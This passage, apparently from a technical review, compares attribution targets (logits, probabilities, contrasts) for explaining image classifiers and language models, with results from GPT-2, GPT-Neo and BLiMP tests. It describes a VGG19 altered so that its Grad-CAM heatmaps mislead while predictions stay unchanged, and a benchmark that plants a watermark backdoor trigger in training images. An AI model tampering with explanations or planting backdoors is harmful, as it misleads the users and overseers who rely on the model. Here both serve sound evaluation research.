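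$$w_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial A_{ijk}}, \qquad H_{ij} = \sum_k w_k A_{ijk}$$

Here $A_{ijk}$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$. Most versions also set negative values of $H$ to zero.

The starting point is VGG19, a standard network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Lerma and Lucas add up the activations of all channels at the top-left position of the last pooling layer, multiply by 10, and add the result to every logit:

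$$z'_c = z_c + g, \qquad g = 10\sum_k A_{00k}$$

All 1,000 probabilities stay the same, and further training would not remove the addition. The altered network would end up with the same weights as the original even if it were trained from scratch with the same initial weights.

The examples are heatmaps for photographs classified as a soccer ball, a maze and a dog. When Grad-CAM is applied to the logit, the altered network's heatmaps highlight the upper-left corner regardless of the class. When it is applied to the probability, they match the original network's heatmaps.

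The corner is a little surprising, because standard Grad-CAM averages gradients over positions. The gradient of $g$ is 10 at the corner and 0 elsewhere, so every weight $w_k$ rises by $10/N$ and the heatmap gains $(10/N)\sum_k A_{ijk}$. This added term maps total activity, so the corner stands out only if it is already very active. Multiplying each gradient by its own activation, without averaging, would add exactly $g$ to the corner and nothing anywhere else. The published maps look more like this second result, and Lerma and Lucas don't discuss the difference. With either method, adding $g$ changes the logit map but not the predictions.

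A heatmap that highlights an irrelevant-looking corner can be correct. If the horse photographs in a training set carry a watermark, the classifier may learn to rely on it, and a good heatmap should show that. In the altered VGG19, by contrast, the added term has no influence on the answer. Lerma and Lucas point out that someone with access to a model repository could make such a change to undermine confidence in a model, and that users would have trouble noticing it.

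A single logit can be made arbitrarily misleading in this way, since the factor of 10 could just as well be 10,000. But Lerma and Lucas had to build the fault into their network. GPT-2's large offset suggests that ordinary training can produce something similar, and the practical importance of the problem depends on how far it occurs in unaltered networks.

### The same map for zebra and elephant

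One way to examine an unaltered network is to explain several classes for the same image and compare the maps. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (Gu, Yang and Tresp, 2018) does this with LRP on three networks trained on ImageNet. For each image, Gu, Yang and Tresp made one map from the logit of each of the three most likely classes, and a fourth from the logits of ten classes picked at random from the top 100. The four maps were almost identical. In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the map for each class highlighted both animals.

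They explain this by the routes that relevance can take. Relevance flows back only through units that were active. Where the network keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, relevance flows back only through the unit that had that value. These routes depend on the image and are the same for every class. Choosing a different class changes which final-layer weights are used, and therefore the amounts of relevance, but it barely changes the overall pattern.

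Their remedy, contrastive LRP, computes the target's map from its logit, $S$, as usual, then subtracts a second map that represents "not zebra" and starts with the same total. To make the second map, CLRP1 spreads $S$ evenly over all the other classes, while CLRP2 reverses the signs of the target's weights in the final layer. Negative values in the difference become zero. With either version, the zebra and elephant maps each show the correct animal.

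CLRP1 resembles mean subtraction but has a larger effect. Subtracting the mean should make little difference with 1,000 classes, but in CLRP1 both maps have the same total, so the parts they share cancel even if the other classes' logits are much lower. However, the result always sums to zero before the clipping, so it no longer explains a difference between logits. In the Paris example, with London as the only competitor, CLRP1 would scale London's scores from 3 and 0 to 5 and 0. "Capital" would then get $3 - 5 = -2$, which clipping turns into 0, the correct score, though largely by coincidence.

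Gu and colleagues also ran two tests on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They checked whether the strongest parts of a map fell inside a box around the target object, and both contrastive versions did this much more often than plain LRP. In the other test, they covered a 9-by-9-pixel patch at the map's highest point with average pixel values and recorded how far the activation of the correct class dropped:

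| Method | AlexNet | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| CLRP1 | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| CLRP2 | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

On VGG16 the contrast barely helps, and guided backpropagation, an older gradient method, does much better. Yet Gu and colleagues count guided backpropagation among the methods whose maps hardly depend on the class. A test that such a method can win doesn't measure how well a map separates classes. The bounding-box test has a similar problem, because many ImageNet photographs have one main object and a map can score well just by highlighting it. The zebra and elephant maps are better evidence, though they are only examples. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that even their contrastive maps look alike when the classes are similar.

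### Birds, cars and other close competitors

*Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) focuses mainly on similar classes and compares three ways to adjust the target's map. Mean contrast subtracts the average map of all the other classes, and max contrast subtracts the map of the strongest competitor. Weighted contrast, which Wang and Wang propose, subtracts the average of all the competitors' maps, weighted by their probabilities. For methods based on a single gradient, weighted contrast is attribution to the log-odds, so one backward pass from the target's probability ranks the pixels the same way, however many classes there are.

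Wang and Wang tested nine networks on ImageNet. They shifted each pixel very slightly in the direction that should help the correct class according to an attribution, and measured the logit, the probability and the accuracy. Weighted contrast raised the probability and the accuracy more than any alternative. In 2025, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge repeated the experiment in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"*. They had to correct an equation, and they learned from Wang and Wang that the real limit on the pixel changes had been 0.003, not the published 0.001. As in the original experiment, weighted and max contrast increased probability and accuracy, while the plain gradient and mean contrast increased the logit.

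To a first approximation, shifting every pixel according to the sign of a quantity's gradient is the fastest way to raise that quantity when each pixel can change by only a limited amount, so the test could hardly have come out differently. But it does show that the direction that raises the logit differs noticeably from the one that raises the probability in nine unmodified networks. If the logit gradient contained little that the competing classes share, raising the logit would have raised the probability almost as well.

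The other main experiment used VGG-16 and five image datasets with easily confused classes. Wang and Wang selected images for which the second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. They made a heatmap for one of the top two classes, kept only the pixels with positive scores or only those with negative scores, and blurred the rest. They measured that class's share of the two classes' combined probability. The table gives the average results for the second most likely class with Grad-CAM.

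| Images (number of classes) | Share before blurring | Positive pixels kept, logit map | Positive pixels kept, weighted map | Negative pixels kept, logit map | Negative pixels kept, weighted map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (200) | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.418 | 0.137 |
| Aircraft (100) | 0.307 | 0.617 | 0.826 | 0.352 | 0.145 |
| Food (101) | 0.286 | 0.669 | 0.888 | 0.317 | 0.085 |
| Flowers (102) | 0.285 | 0.539 | 0.805 | 0.369 | 0.110 |
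| Cars (196) | 0.279 | 0.552 | 0.830 | 0.405 | 0.102 |

A class's share should fall when only the pixels that supposedly count against it remain, but with the logit map it rose on all five collections. Blurring destroys information, which pushes the two shares towards one half and may account for much of that rise. But blurring was also a problem for the weighted maps, and with them the share still fell clearly. For the birds, Eriksson and colleagues got similar results after matching the number of pixels that the two methods altered.

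They also object, fairly, that every measure in these experiments is based on the probability, so a method that explains the probability was bound to do well. The share in the table depends only on the difference between two logits, and a weighted contrast explains nearly the same thing when two classes dominate, so its success is not very informative. The logit map's poor performance is more informative, because it shows that when two birds look alike, what raises one logit is a bad guide to why the network ranks one bird above the other.

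Mean contrast did no better. With 200 bird classes, its maps looked almost the same as those from plain Grad-CAM, as the algebra predicts. Max contrast has a different drawback, since its maps for the top two classes are always exact opposites and leave out the other classes. In one photograph, the network gave groove-billed ani a probability of 0.484, fish crow 0.251 and shiny cowbird 0.182. The weighted maps showed that the bird's head counted more towards cowbird than towards ani, which the max contrast maps did not show.

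All these images were close calls. Eriksson and colleagues also tested bird images where the second class had a probability below 0.1, and the contrastive and ordinary heatmaps looked the same. When only the positive pixels were kept, the top class's share was 0.981 for the logit map and 0.979 for the weighted map. They conclude that the contrast makes little difference when one class dominates, but the share started at 0.985 and had almost no room to rise. When only the negative pixels were kept, it fell to 0.442 for the logit map and 0.351 for the weighted map. This gap of 0.09 is smaller than the 0.16 for the close calls, but the weighted map still has an advantage.

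### A trigger planted by the experimenters

A fairer comparison needs a right answer that doesn't come from either the logit or the probability. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, created one by planting a backdoor. They stamped a faint watermark, the trigger, on 10% of the training images and relabelled those images as one chosen class. The retrained network then gave that class for nearly any image with the trigger, and otherwise worked almost as well as before:

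| Image collection | Triggered images given the chosen class | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy of a network without the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes of small photographs) | 100% | 92.8% | 94.3% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| ImageNet | 99.8% | 71.7% | 72.4% |

An attribution method should therefore attribute the output to the trigger. Yang and colleagues selected as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the trigger covers and replaced them with the corresponding pixels from the clean image. They recorded what fraction of the trigger the method had found and whether the network still gave the chosen class. Because the replacement pixels come from the clean image, the repaired image looks more natural than one with pixels blanked out.

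Yang and colleagues tested nine methods. Methods based on class activation maps, such as Grad-CAM, did better when they explained the probability, while methods that integrate gradients along a path did better with the logit. For plain gradient methods, neither choice consistently led to more successful repairs, but explaining the logit found more of the trigger. Yang and colleagues show the sizes of these differences only in charts. They also scored the repairs by how far the logits and the probabilities of the two classes returned to normal, and the pattern across methods was the same on both measures. This at least partly answers the objection to Wang and Wang's tests.

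The result contradicts earlier advice. Lerma and Lucas had recommended probabilities for integrated gradients but logits for Grad-CAM, because the gradient of the probability vanishes when the network is nearly certain. That worry seems misplaced for Grad-CAM, since a smaller gradient doesn't change the ranking of the pixels unless the numbers become too small for the computer to represent. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, from 2025, also favours the probability for Grad-CAM, and shows an image in which using it stops the map from highlighting a boxer dog. The right choice for integrated gradients is less clear. Yang and colleagues recommend the logit in their main text, but their appendix lists the probability as the setting for these methods, so it is uncertain which their final rankings used.

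They also compared Wang and Wang's weighted contrast with the best setting for each group of methods. It did about as well for methods that integrate gradients and worse for plain gradient methods. For class activation maps, the discussion describes it as worse, but the highlighted summary describes it as competitive. For Grad-CAM there should be no difference, so any gap must come from rounding or a different implementation.

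More importantly, a trigger is an easy case for attribution to a single logit. It has to raise one class above all the others, whatever else is in the image, so it resembles "France" in the Paris example. The benchmark has no input like "capital", which raises the target and its main competitors together. Attribution to a single logit can therefore do well on this benchmark and still mislead when the same input supports several classes.

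The gap between explaining logits and explaining probabilities narrowed as the number of classes grew. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the softmax, which they say spreads probability more evenly when there are more classes. That isn't true in general, because a network can be as certain with 1,000 classes as with 10. The three datasets also differ in image size and type, and the ImageNet network was larger, so the number of classes may not have caused the narrowing.

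### From a thousand classes to a vocabulary

A language model with 50,000 tokens has 50 times as many possible answers as an ImageNet classifier, which makes mean subtraction even weaker. A contrast weighted by probability depends instead on how the probability is divided among the answers, and it probably has a larger effect in language models. A photograph of a zebra has one correct label, and the network is often nearly certain of it, whereas a sentence usually has several acceptable next words. Close calls like those that Wang and Wang selected should therefore be much more common in text. If Yin and Neubig are right that grammar and meaning both affect the choice of a word, competing words also share more kinds of evidence than two birds, which compete mainly because they look alike. These are inferences from how text works, and none of the classifier experiments tests them.

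Architecture is another reason for caution. Gu and colleagues blame the near-identical LRP maps on units that switch off completely and on pooling layers, which keep only the largest of neighbouring values. A typical language model has no such pooling layers, so its maps for different tokens may differ more even before any contrast is applied. Eriksson and colleagues tested a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and treats them as tokens. Grad-CAM mostly produced nonsense on it. A method that traces attention back through the layers worked better. With that method, the contrast sharpened the map when pad thai and rice had similar scores but changed little when one dish scored much higher. These results come from a handful of example images.

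The tests don't transfer easily to text either. Blurring part of a photograph leaves something like a photograph, but deleting a word often leaves an ungrammatical sentence. A box around a zebra shows roughly where the evidence for "zebra" should be, whereas in most sentences nobody can say in advance which word should get the credit.

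## Tests on sentences whose deciding word is known

In some sentences, grammar determines which earlier word decides between two continuations. After "A report about the Impressionists", for example, the correct verb is "has", not "have", because "report" is singular. An experimenter can therefore take two continuations that differ in one grammatical respect and check how highly an attribution method ranks the word that decides between them.

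The test assumes that the model relies on the word that the verb must agree with. "Impressionists" makes this assumption more plausible, because it is plural and stands right before the verb. A model that relied on the nearest noun would rank "have" above "has", so one that ranks "has" higher has probably used "report".

### Barking, crying and walking

Yin and Neubig used this design to compare attribution with and without a foil. They illustrate the benefit they hoped for with the prompt "Can you stop the dog from". Without a foil, "from" gets the top score for "barking". With "crying" as the foil, "dog" counts in favour of "barking", since dogs don't typically cry. With "walking" as the foil, "stop" counts in its favour, presumably because people want barking to stop more often than walking.

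The paper's preprint has similar examples from translation, where the foil is often obvious. When a model translates "You cannot bring your dog here" into French, "your" can become the polite "votre" or the familiar "ton". Without a foil, only English words get high scores, and they don't explain the politeness. With "ton" as the foil, "Vous" and "pouvez", the polite forms already in the translation, also get high scores.

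For each method, the contrastive score replaces the target logit with the logit difference (with $g_t$ and $g_f$ again standing for the gradients of the two logits):

| Method | Score with a foil |
|---|---|
| Gradient norm | $\lVert g_t - g_f \rVert_1$ |
| Gradient times input | $(g_t - g_f)\cdot x_i$ |
| Erasure | $[z_t(x) - z_t(x_{\neg i})] - [z_f(x) - z_f(x_{\neg i})]$ |

Yin and Neubig are a little vague about which quantity they attribute. They call it the model's output and give the logit as an example, but they refer to probabilities when discussing limitations. If they used probabilities, the scores without a foil would already reflect some of the competition from other tokens.

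### Results on BLiMP

The sentences come from BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets with 1,000 pairs of English sentences each. The two sentences in a pair are nearly identical, but only one is grammatical. Yin and Neubig chose sets from five areas of grammar and wrote a rule for each area that finds the deciding word automatically. (They count 12 sets, but their full results list 11.)

| Area of grammar | Example with both continuations | Deciding word | Sets listed |
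|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun and the noun it refers to | Katherine can't help herself / himself | Katherine | 2 |
| Verb and the nouns it allows | Amanda was respected by some waitresses / picture | respected | 1 |
| Determiner and noun | Phillip was lifting this mouse / mice | this | 4 |
| Words like "ever" that need a suitable context | Even these trucks have often / ever slowed | Even | 1 |
| Subject and verb | A sketch of lights doesn't / don't appear | sketch | 3 |

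They tested a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion. One measure, the mean reciprocal rank, gives a sentence 1 if the deciding word ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on, then averages over all sentences. They also counted the words ranked above the deciding word, which gives nearly the same information. Their third measure, the dot product, adds up the scores that the deciding words receive. It favours gradient norm because gradient norm never gives a negative score.

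The table shows mean reciprocal ranks averaged over the sets:

| Method | GPT-2, no foil | GPT-2, with foil | GPT-Neo, no foil | GPT-Neo, with foil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gradient times input | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Erasure | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.58 | | 0.59 | |

Adding a foil raised every average, by 0.02 to 0.07. These gains are modest, but the two gradient methods without a foil did no better than random scores. Random scores do well because the sentences are short, and they reach 0.85 in one of the subject-verb sets, where the verb often comes after only a word or two.

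On the dot product, the foil made gradient times input worse for GPT-2, lowering its score from 0.25 to 0.15. The foil improved all three methods on all three measures when GPT-2 gave a higher probability to the grammatical continuation, but the results were mixed when it gave a higher probability to the ungrammatical one. The mixed results are hard to interpret because a model that gets the agreement wrong may not have used the deciding word properly, in which case a faithful attribution is less likely to rank that word first.

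### Where the foil made the ranking worse

The results vary widely between the sets, which the averages don't show. The preprint by Yin and Neubig lists the scores for every set, which gives 66 comparisons (11 sets, three methods and two models). The foil raised the mean reciprocal rank in 41 of them and lowered it in 25.

For GPT-2 there is a clear pattern. In the seven sets where the deciding word stands on average two or more places before the prediction, the foil helped every method every time. In the four sets where it usually stands directly before the prediction, the foil hurt in 10 of 12 comparisons. Two of the determiner sets differ only in whether an adjective comes between the determiner and the noun. The scores for gradient times input on GPT-2 were:

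| Example | No foil | With foil | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| this mouse / mice | 0.984 | 0.507 | 0.437 |
| this upset child / children | 0.345 | 0.448 | 0.401 |

In both cases the noun must be singular because of "this". Without a foil, the method almost always ranks "this" first when it is the last word of the prompt, but does worse than random scores when an adjective comes last instead. The near-perfect 0.984 therefore reflects a preference for the last word, which happens to be the right answer in that set, and is little evidence of sensitivity to grammar. Yin and Neubig draw a similar conclusion from the correlation between the foil's benefit and the distance of the deciding word (0.84 for gradient times input, 0.73 for gradient norm and 0.62 for erasure).

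That explains why the single logit did so well on "this mouse", but not why the contrast did so badly. "This" is the only word that rules out "mice", and a logit difference should have detected it. Contrastive erasure did even worse on this set, at 0.352, below random scores. The same method reached 0.755 on GPT-Neo, so the failure isn't inherent in the contrast, but the paper doesn't explain it.

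GPT-Neo also departs from the pattern in other ways. The correlations with distance were 0.56, 0.41 and −0.51, which could easily be chance with so few sets. Gradient times input without a foil did not favour the last word. Adding a foil made it worse in 8 of the 11 sets but improved erasure in 9. Yin and Neubig's claim that single-logit scores usually favour the last word therefore fits GPT-2 much better than GPT-Neo.

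Some of the answers in the key are doubtful too. In "Even these trucks have ever slowed", "ever" is wrong because no word like "not" or "never" comes before it. Attribution to the words in the sentence can't identify a missing word, but the key gives "Even" as the deciding word. On GPT-Neo, the foil lowered erasure's score on this set from 0.960 to 0.556, which would be the contrast's worst failure on that model if the key were right.

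### Foils that call for the same evidence

Yin and Neubig also used the contrast to explore how GPT-2 makes grammatical choices. They expected the same evidence to rule out foils of the same linguistic kind. For each of eight parts of speech, they took the 10 most frequent words as targets, with the 10,000 most frequent vocabulary items as foils and 500 sentences per target. For each target and foil, they joined the contrastive scores from all 500 sentences into one list. They then grouped the foils with k-means, an algorithm that clusters similar lists. With two attribution methods, this took 800 million explanations.

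Many of the clusters make linguistic sense. When the target was "he", one cluster was "she", "her", "herself", "hers" and capitalised forms. When it was "man", one cluster contained mostly inanimate nouns, such as "fruit", "ship" and "acid". "Page" had a cluster of plural nouns, and "go" had one of singular verbs. "Black" had one cluster of colours and another of nationalities and regions. Similar embeddings don't fully explain the clusters, because the closest embeddings to "she" include "he", "they" and "it", which are not in the cluster with "she".

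Within a cluster, one can see which input words favoured the target over the foils. In a sentence about black holes, "relativity" favoured "black" over other colours. The verbs "dating" and "traced" favoured "back". When the model produced a pronoun of the wrong gender, earlier names and pronouns of another gender had often influenced the choice.

These are selected examples, and some other clusters are much more mixed. For the target "his", one cluster contained "the", "you", "not", "what", "there" and an opening bracket. Yin and Neubig don't report how often the clusters match a grammatical category.

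For gradient times input, the clusters don't depend on the contrast at all. The scores for two foils $f$ and $f'$ differ at input token $i$ by

$$(g_t - g_f)\cdot x_i - (g_t - g_{f'})\cdot x_i = (g_{f'} - g_f)\cdot x_i$$

The target cancels out of the distances between lists, which are all that k-means uses, so k-means would find the same clusters from the foils' single-logit scores (assuming that nobody rescales the scores first). The target affects the clusters only through the choice of sentences. The clusters still indicate that words of the same grammatical kind get similar single-logit scores from the same text. If the same input words raise "she", "her" and "hers" together, a high score for one of them doesn't show why the model preferred it to the others.

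### Tracing a logit back to the words

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, repeated the test with a method called ALTI-Logit. It relies on the fact that a transformer builds its last internal state by addition. The state starts as the embedding $x^0$ of the last token, and each layer adds the outputs of two blocks to it. The attention block brings in information from the other positions in the text, while the feed-forward block processes each position separately. The logit therefore splits into the same parts (apart from rescaling and some constants), each multiplied by the target's row $w_t$ of the final matrix:

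$$z_t = w_t\cdot x^0 + \sum_l w_t\cdot m^l + \sum_l\sum_j w_t\cdot a^l_j$$

where $m^l$ is the output of the feed-forward block in layer $l$ and $a^l_j$ is the part of the attention output that comes from position $j$. The simpler of the two methods in the paper, called Logit, adds up the attention terms for each position over all layers and gives the total to the word at that position.

The trouble with Logit is that, after a few layers, the state at the position of "dog" also contains information from the words before it. ALTI-Logit estimates what share of each state comes from each input word and divides the contributions accordingly. In an example from the paper, two positions in some layer add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the state at the first position and a quarter of the state at the second, so its score is $10\cdot\frac{1}{2} + 4\cdot\frac{1}{4}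 = 6$. ALTI-Logit doesn't assign the feed-forward contributions to any word, so the words' scores don't add up to the whole logit.

ALTI-Logit uses the same shares for every target, so a word's contrastive score is its score for the target minus its score for the foil. For "A report about the Impressionists has", with "have" as the foil, ALTI-Logit attributes the choice of "has" to "report". Contrastive gradient norm, gradient times input and erasure all fail to identify "report", and they disagree with one another.

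Ferrando and colleagues used nine of the BLiMP sets. They left out two subject-verb sets because many of those sentences begin like "Many people have", where both "many" and "people" indicate the plural and the model could use either word. They added two collections of longer sentences. One has Wikipedia sentences with one to four nouns of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. The other has sentences like "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to", which should end with "Evelyn". The key for these sentences lists the first "Evelyn" as the deciding word. Other researchers have mapped in detail how GPT-2 does this task.

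All methods in the next table use a foil. The scores are mean reciprocal ranks for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, and the first two columns average the published scores of the individual sets.

| Method | BLiMP | Subject-verb sentences | Indirect-object sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.70 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Logit | 0.72 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Erasure | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Gradient norm | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
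| Gradient times input | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Random scores | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

ALTI-Logit and Logit do best overall, but gradient norm beats both on "respected by some waitresses" and on the questionable "Even" sentences. ALTI-Logit does better than Logit when the deciding word is far away, as in the long subject-verb sentences, and worse when a determiner and its noun are close together.

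The perfect scores in the last column need some caution. The sentence contains both "Lee" and "Evelyn", and "Lee" is ruled out because the name appears twice. Chen and colleagues describe parts of GPT-2 that suppress the repeated name. A faithful answer to "why Evelyn and not Lee?" might therefore give the second "Lee" as much credit as "Evelyn", but that answer would be wrong according to the key.

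Contrastive gradient times input does no better than random scores on BLiMP here, although Yin and Neubig's figures for the same nine sets and the same size of GPT-2 average 0.61. Their figure without a foil was 0.52, so the improvement they found from adding one is about as large as the difference between the two papers' results for the contrastive method. Both papers report 0.63 for contrastive erasure.

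Ferrando and colleagues connect the scores with the model's behavior in one respect. In sentences where GPT-2 preferred the ungrammatical continuation, ALTI-Logit attributed less of the logit difference to the deciding word. They infer that the model is much more likely to fail when that word contributes little. That may be right, but the logit difference that ALTI-Logit divides up also determines which continuation the model prefers. When the difference is negative, as it is in these sentences, most of its parts are likely to be smaller too.

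### A corrected answer key

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* compares ALTI-Logit with LRP and AttnLRP, again on Wikipedia sentences in which nouns of the opposite number separate the subject from the verb. The paper found that the earlier answer key, by Ferrando and colleagues, marked the first subject in the sentence as the deciding word even when it belonged to a different verb. This error lowered ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank on the smallest GPT-2 to about 0.60, compared with 0.81 on a corrected key and a cleaned-up set of about 28,600 sentences. The subject-verb column above therefore probably understates how well the better methods perform.

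Every method explains the same target, the logit of the verb form that the model predicted minus the logit of the other form, so the study can't show whether this contrast works better than a single logit. It does show how much the results depend on factors other than the target. BERT, unlike the other two models, fills a gap in a sentence and sees the words on both sides of it. These are the study's mean reciprocal ranks for sentences where the model chose the correct form.

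| Method | BERT (base) | GPT-2 (smallest) | Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.808 | 0.623 |
| LRP | 0.637 | 0.706 | 0.533 |
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.634 | 0.814 |
| Gradient norm | 0.718 | 0.551 | 0.366 |
| Gradient times input | 0.316 | 0.353 | 0.407 |
| Random scores | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.326 |

With the same target, the scores for GPT-2 range from chance level to 0.81, depending on the attribution method. This spread is far larger than the average gain of 0.02 to 0.07 from adding a foil in Yin and Neubig's experiments, though those used different sentences. A method can therefore score poorly even with a good target. No method is best for all three models, and the paper doesn't establish why.

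The subject received at most 41% of the total positive score, whatever the method or model. For Llama, ALTI-Logit gave a high score to the marker that begins every text, which carries no information about whether the subject is singular. Some of the credit given to other words may be correct, since they can also favour "has" over "have", but the key can't be used to check this.

### Does the test favour the contrast?

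One objection to using these experiments as evidence for contrastive attribution is that the correct answer is the word that decides between two continuations, but only the contrastive methods are given both. Single-logit attribution instead looks for what raised the logit of "has". In "A report about the Impressionists", the word "Impressionists" may raise that logit a good deal just because a verb should come next. An attribution that ranks "Impressionists" first could therefore be right about the logit and still fail the test.

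The Paris example has the same problem. If the answer key lists what separates Paris from London, it contains only "France". The logit difference identifies "France", so it scores better than the single logit, which ranks "capital" first. If the key instead listed what made a city name likely, it would include "capital", and the single logit would score better. None of these studies uses such a key.

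The objection is right that these tests can't show contrastive scores are more faithful in general, because each kind of score could be faithful to its own target. But they do show that single-logit scores are a poor guide to one common kind of question. Someone who asks why a model wrote "herself" usually wants to know why it didn't write "himself". For GPT-2, the two gradient methods without a foil ranked the deciding word no higher than random scores did. The problem is easy to miss in the adjective example, "this mouse", where single-logit scores give the right answer, probably for the wrong reason.

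The test favours the contrast by supplying the right foil, so the contrast's failures are more informative. The foil helped in only 41 of the 66 comparisons, so having the right one is not enough. The foil made gradient times input on GPT-Neo worse more often than better, and in Ferrando and colleagues' version of the test, contrastive gradient times input was at chance on GPT-2 too. Erasure supports the contrast most consistently, with gains in 18 of 22 comparisons.

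All three studies also give the contrastive methods the best possible foil, the word the key was built around, and none tested a less suitable one. In the "barking" example, replacing "crying" with "walking" changes which word gets the credit. It remains open how well a contrast works in ordinary text, where no key identifies the appropriate foil and someone has to guess it.

None of these tests includes the mean-subtracted logit or log-probability. Yin and Neubig compare the single logit with a logit difference, and the other two studies use only logit differences. Chen and colleagues subtract the vocabulary average when they score input words, but they check those scores by removing words, not by using grammatical pairs.

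This gap matters especially for GPT-2, whose raw logits have a large arbitrary offset. A logit difference removes both that offset and the evidence that two verb forms share, so one can't tell which removal produced the improvement. The offset may have contributed. For GPT-2, erasure gave the deciding words an average total score of −0.21 without a foil and 0.27 with one. In the two subject-verb sets that Ferrando and colleagues later dropped, the scores without a foil were below −0.5. Taken literally, this means that removing the subject *raised* the logit of the correct verb. For GPT-Neo, the average was 0.30 without a foil and 0.32 with one.

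If removing a word from GPT-2's input raises all the logits together, subtracting the vocabulary average would correct the negative scores as well as a foil does, without anyone having to choose a foil. But a common shift doesn't fully explain the scores, which averaged −0.51 on sentences where GPT-2 ranked the grammatical continuation higher and 0.44 where it ranked the ungrammatical one higher. Running the same sentences with the mean-subtracted logit as a third target would show how much of the foil's benefit on GPT-2 comes from removing the common shift and how much from removing evidence that the two continuations share.

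## Tests that alter the prompt, and failures on standard benchmarks

Most prompts have no label showing which word decided the output, so researchers usually check an attribution by altering the prompt and measuring how the model's output changes. A deletion test removes or masks tokens one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and reruns the model after each. The sooner the output falls, the better the ranking. An insertion test starts from a blank prompt and restores the highest-scoring tokens first. Both tests require choosing which output to measure, which is the same decision as choosing an attribution target.

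### The output that a test watches

In the Paris example, attribution to the Paris logit ranks "capital" first. Attribution to the log-probability, or to the difference between Paris and London, ranks "France" first. There are only two words to remove, so both rankings end up in the same place and only the first removal matters:

| Output watched | Full prompt | "capital" removed | "France" removed | Better ranking |
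|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris logit | 5 | 2 | 3 | "capital" first |
| Paris logit minus the average logit | 15 | 12 | 13 | "capital" first |
| Probability of Paris | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.32 | "France" first |
| Paris logit minus London logit | 2 | 2 | 0 | "France" first |

The single-logit ranking is the more faithful one if we measure the logit but the less faithful one if we measure the probability, even though the model and the rankings are the same.

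Erasure has this advantage by definition. It ranks first the word whose removal lowers the target most, so no other ranking can do better on the first step of a test that measures the same quantity. The advantage is less certain at later steps because words interact, and it is weaker for gradient methods because they only estimate the drop.

Some tests instead count how many tokens must change before the model predicts something else. This number depends on the gap between the target and its strongest competitor, so these tests also favour contrasts. Removing "France" produces a three-way tie, while removing "capital" leaves Paris ahead.

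Some outputs are still better to measure than others. A raw logit can change by any amount without affecting what the model writes, so a test that measures it can give a high score to a ranking that picks out words with no effect on the model's writing. The probability and the predicted token are better measures of the model's behavior, and a single-logit attribution that does poorly on a test using either one has failed at something people want from it.

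The GPT-2 experiment by Chen and colleagues is a cleaner comparison than most because they changed only the attribution target, keeping the same method (AttnLRP) and measuring the same output (the probability). Subtracting the vocabulary average from the logit helped a lot, and this can't be because the attribution and the test used the same quantity, since the test didn't measure the mean-subtracted logit. But the gain concerns GPT-2's offset rather than competition between plausible tokens.

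### Judging a method together with its question

Nguyen argues that an attribution score has no meaning until someone states five things: the model score it explains, what stays fixed, which output it concerns, how the model generates text, and which tokens may receive credit. Nguyen calls this statement an attribution contract. A faithfulness test should alter only the tokens that may receive credit and measure the change in the same score that the attribution explained.

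The paper's example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token may receive credit for "noir", most of it goes to "Le chien est", which the model has just written. If only the prompt may receive credit, most of it goes to "black". Both maps can be right, but the first is not evidence that the prompt hardly mattered.

On 120 short questions, Nguyen found that integrated gradients gave 29% of the total score (ignoring signs) to the model's own generated words and 25% to the question. Holding those words fixed, so that only the prompt could receive credit, produced a ranking of the prompt tokens that had a correlation of 0.63 with the original. Switching the target from logit to log-probability had given a correlation of 0.57. Changing the target therefore reorders the prompt tokens about as much as changing which tokens can receive credit, even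 though the latter more obviously changes what is being measured.

Under this rule, single-logit attribution is tested against the logit and contrastive attribution against the logit difference, so both can pass. In the Paris example, both get perfect scores. The single-logit ranking deserves its score, since "capital" did raise the Paris logit most, but the tests don't show which ranking to use. Nguyen accepts this, and says that the choice of contract depends on what the user wants to explain.

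An attribution target can also be precisely defined and still useless. If two models give the same probabilities on every text, single-logit attributions could still credit different words in each model while being perfectly faithful to both. Testing a method against its own target is a fair way to check the method, but whether that target fits the question needs a separate argument. The raw logit is a poor fit for the question "why did the model write Paris?"

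The paper's deletion and insertion tests show that a method can pass by its own standard despite other faults. The rankings beat random ones for 91% of the generated tokens under deletion and 78% under insertion, even though integrated gradients' attributions were far from adding up to the total they should on this model. The size of that error correlated only weakly with the test results (−0.26 and −0.22). An incorrect sum therefore doesn't make a ranking worthless, although beating a random order is a low bar. It isn't clear whether these tests measured the logit, which the attributions explained, or the log-probability, which Nguyen's table lists for this setting. None of the experiments uses a logit difference.

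### Edited text instead of missing words

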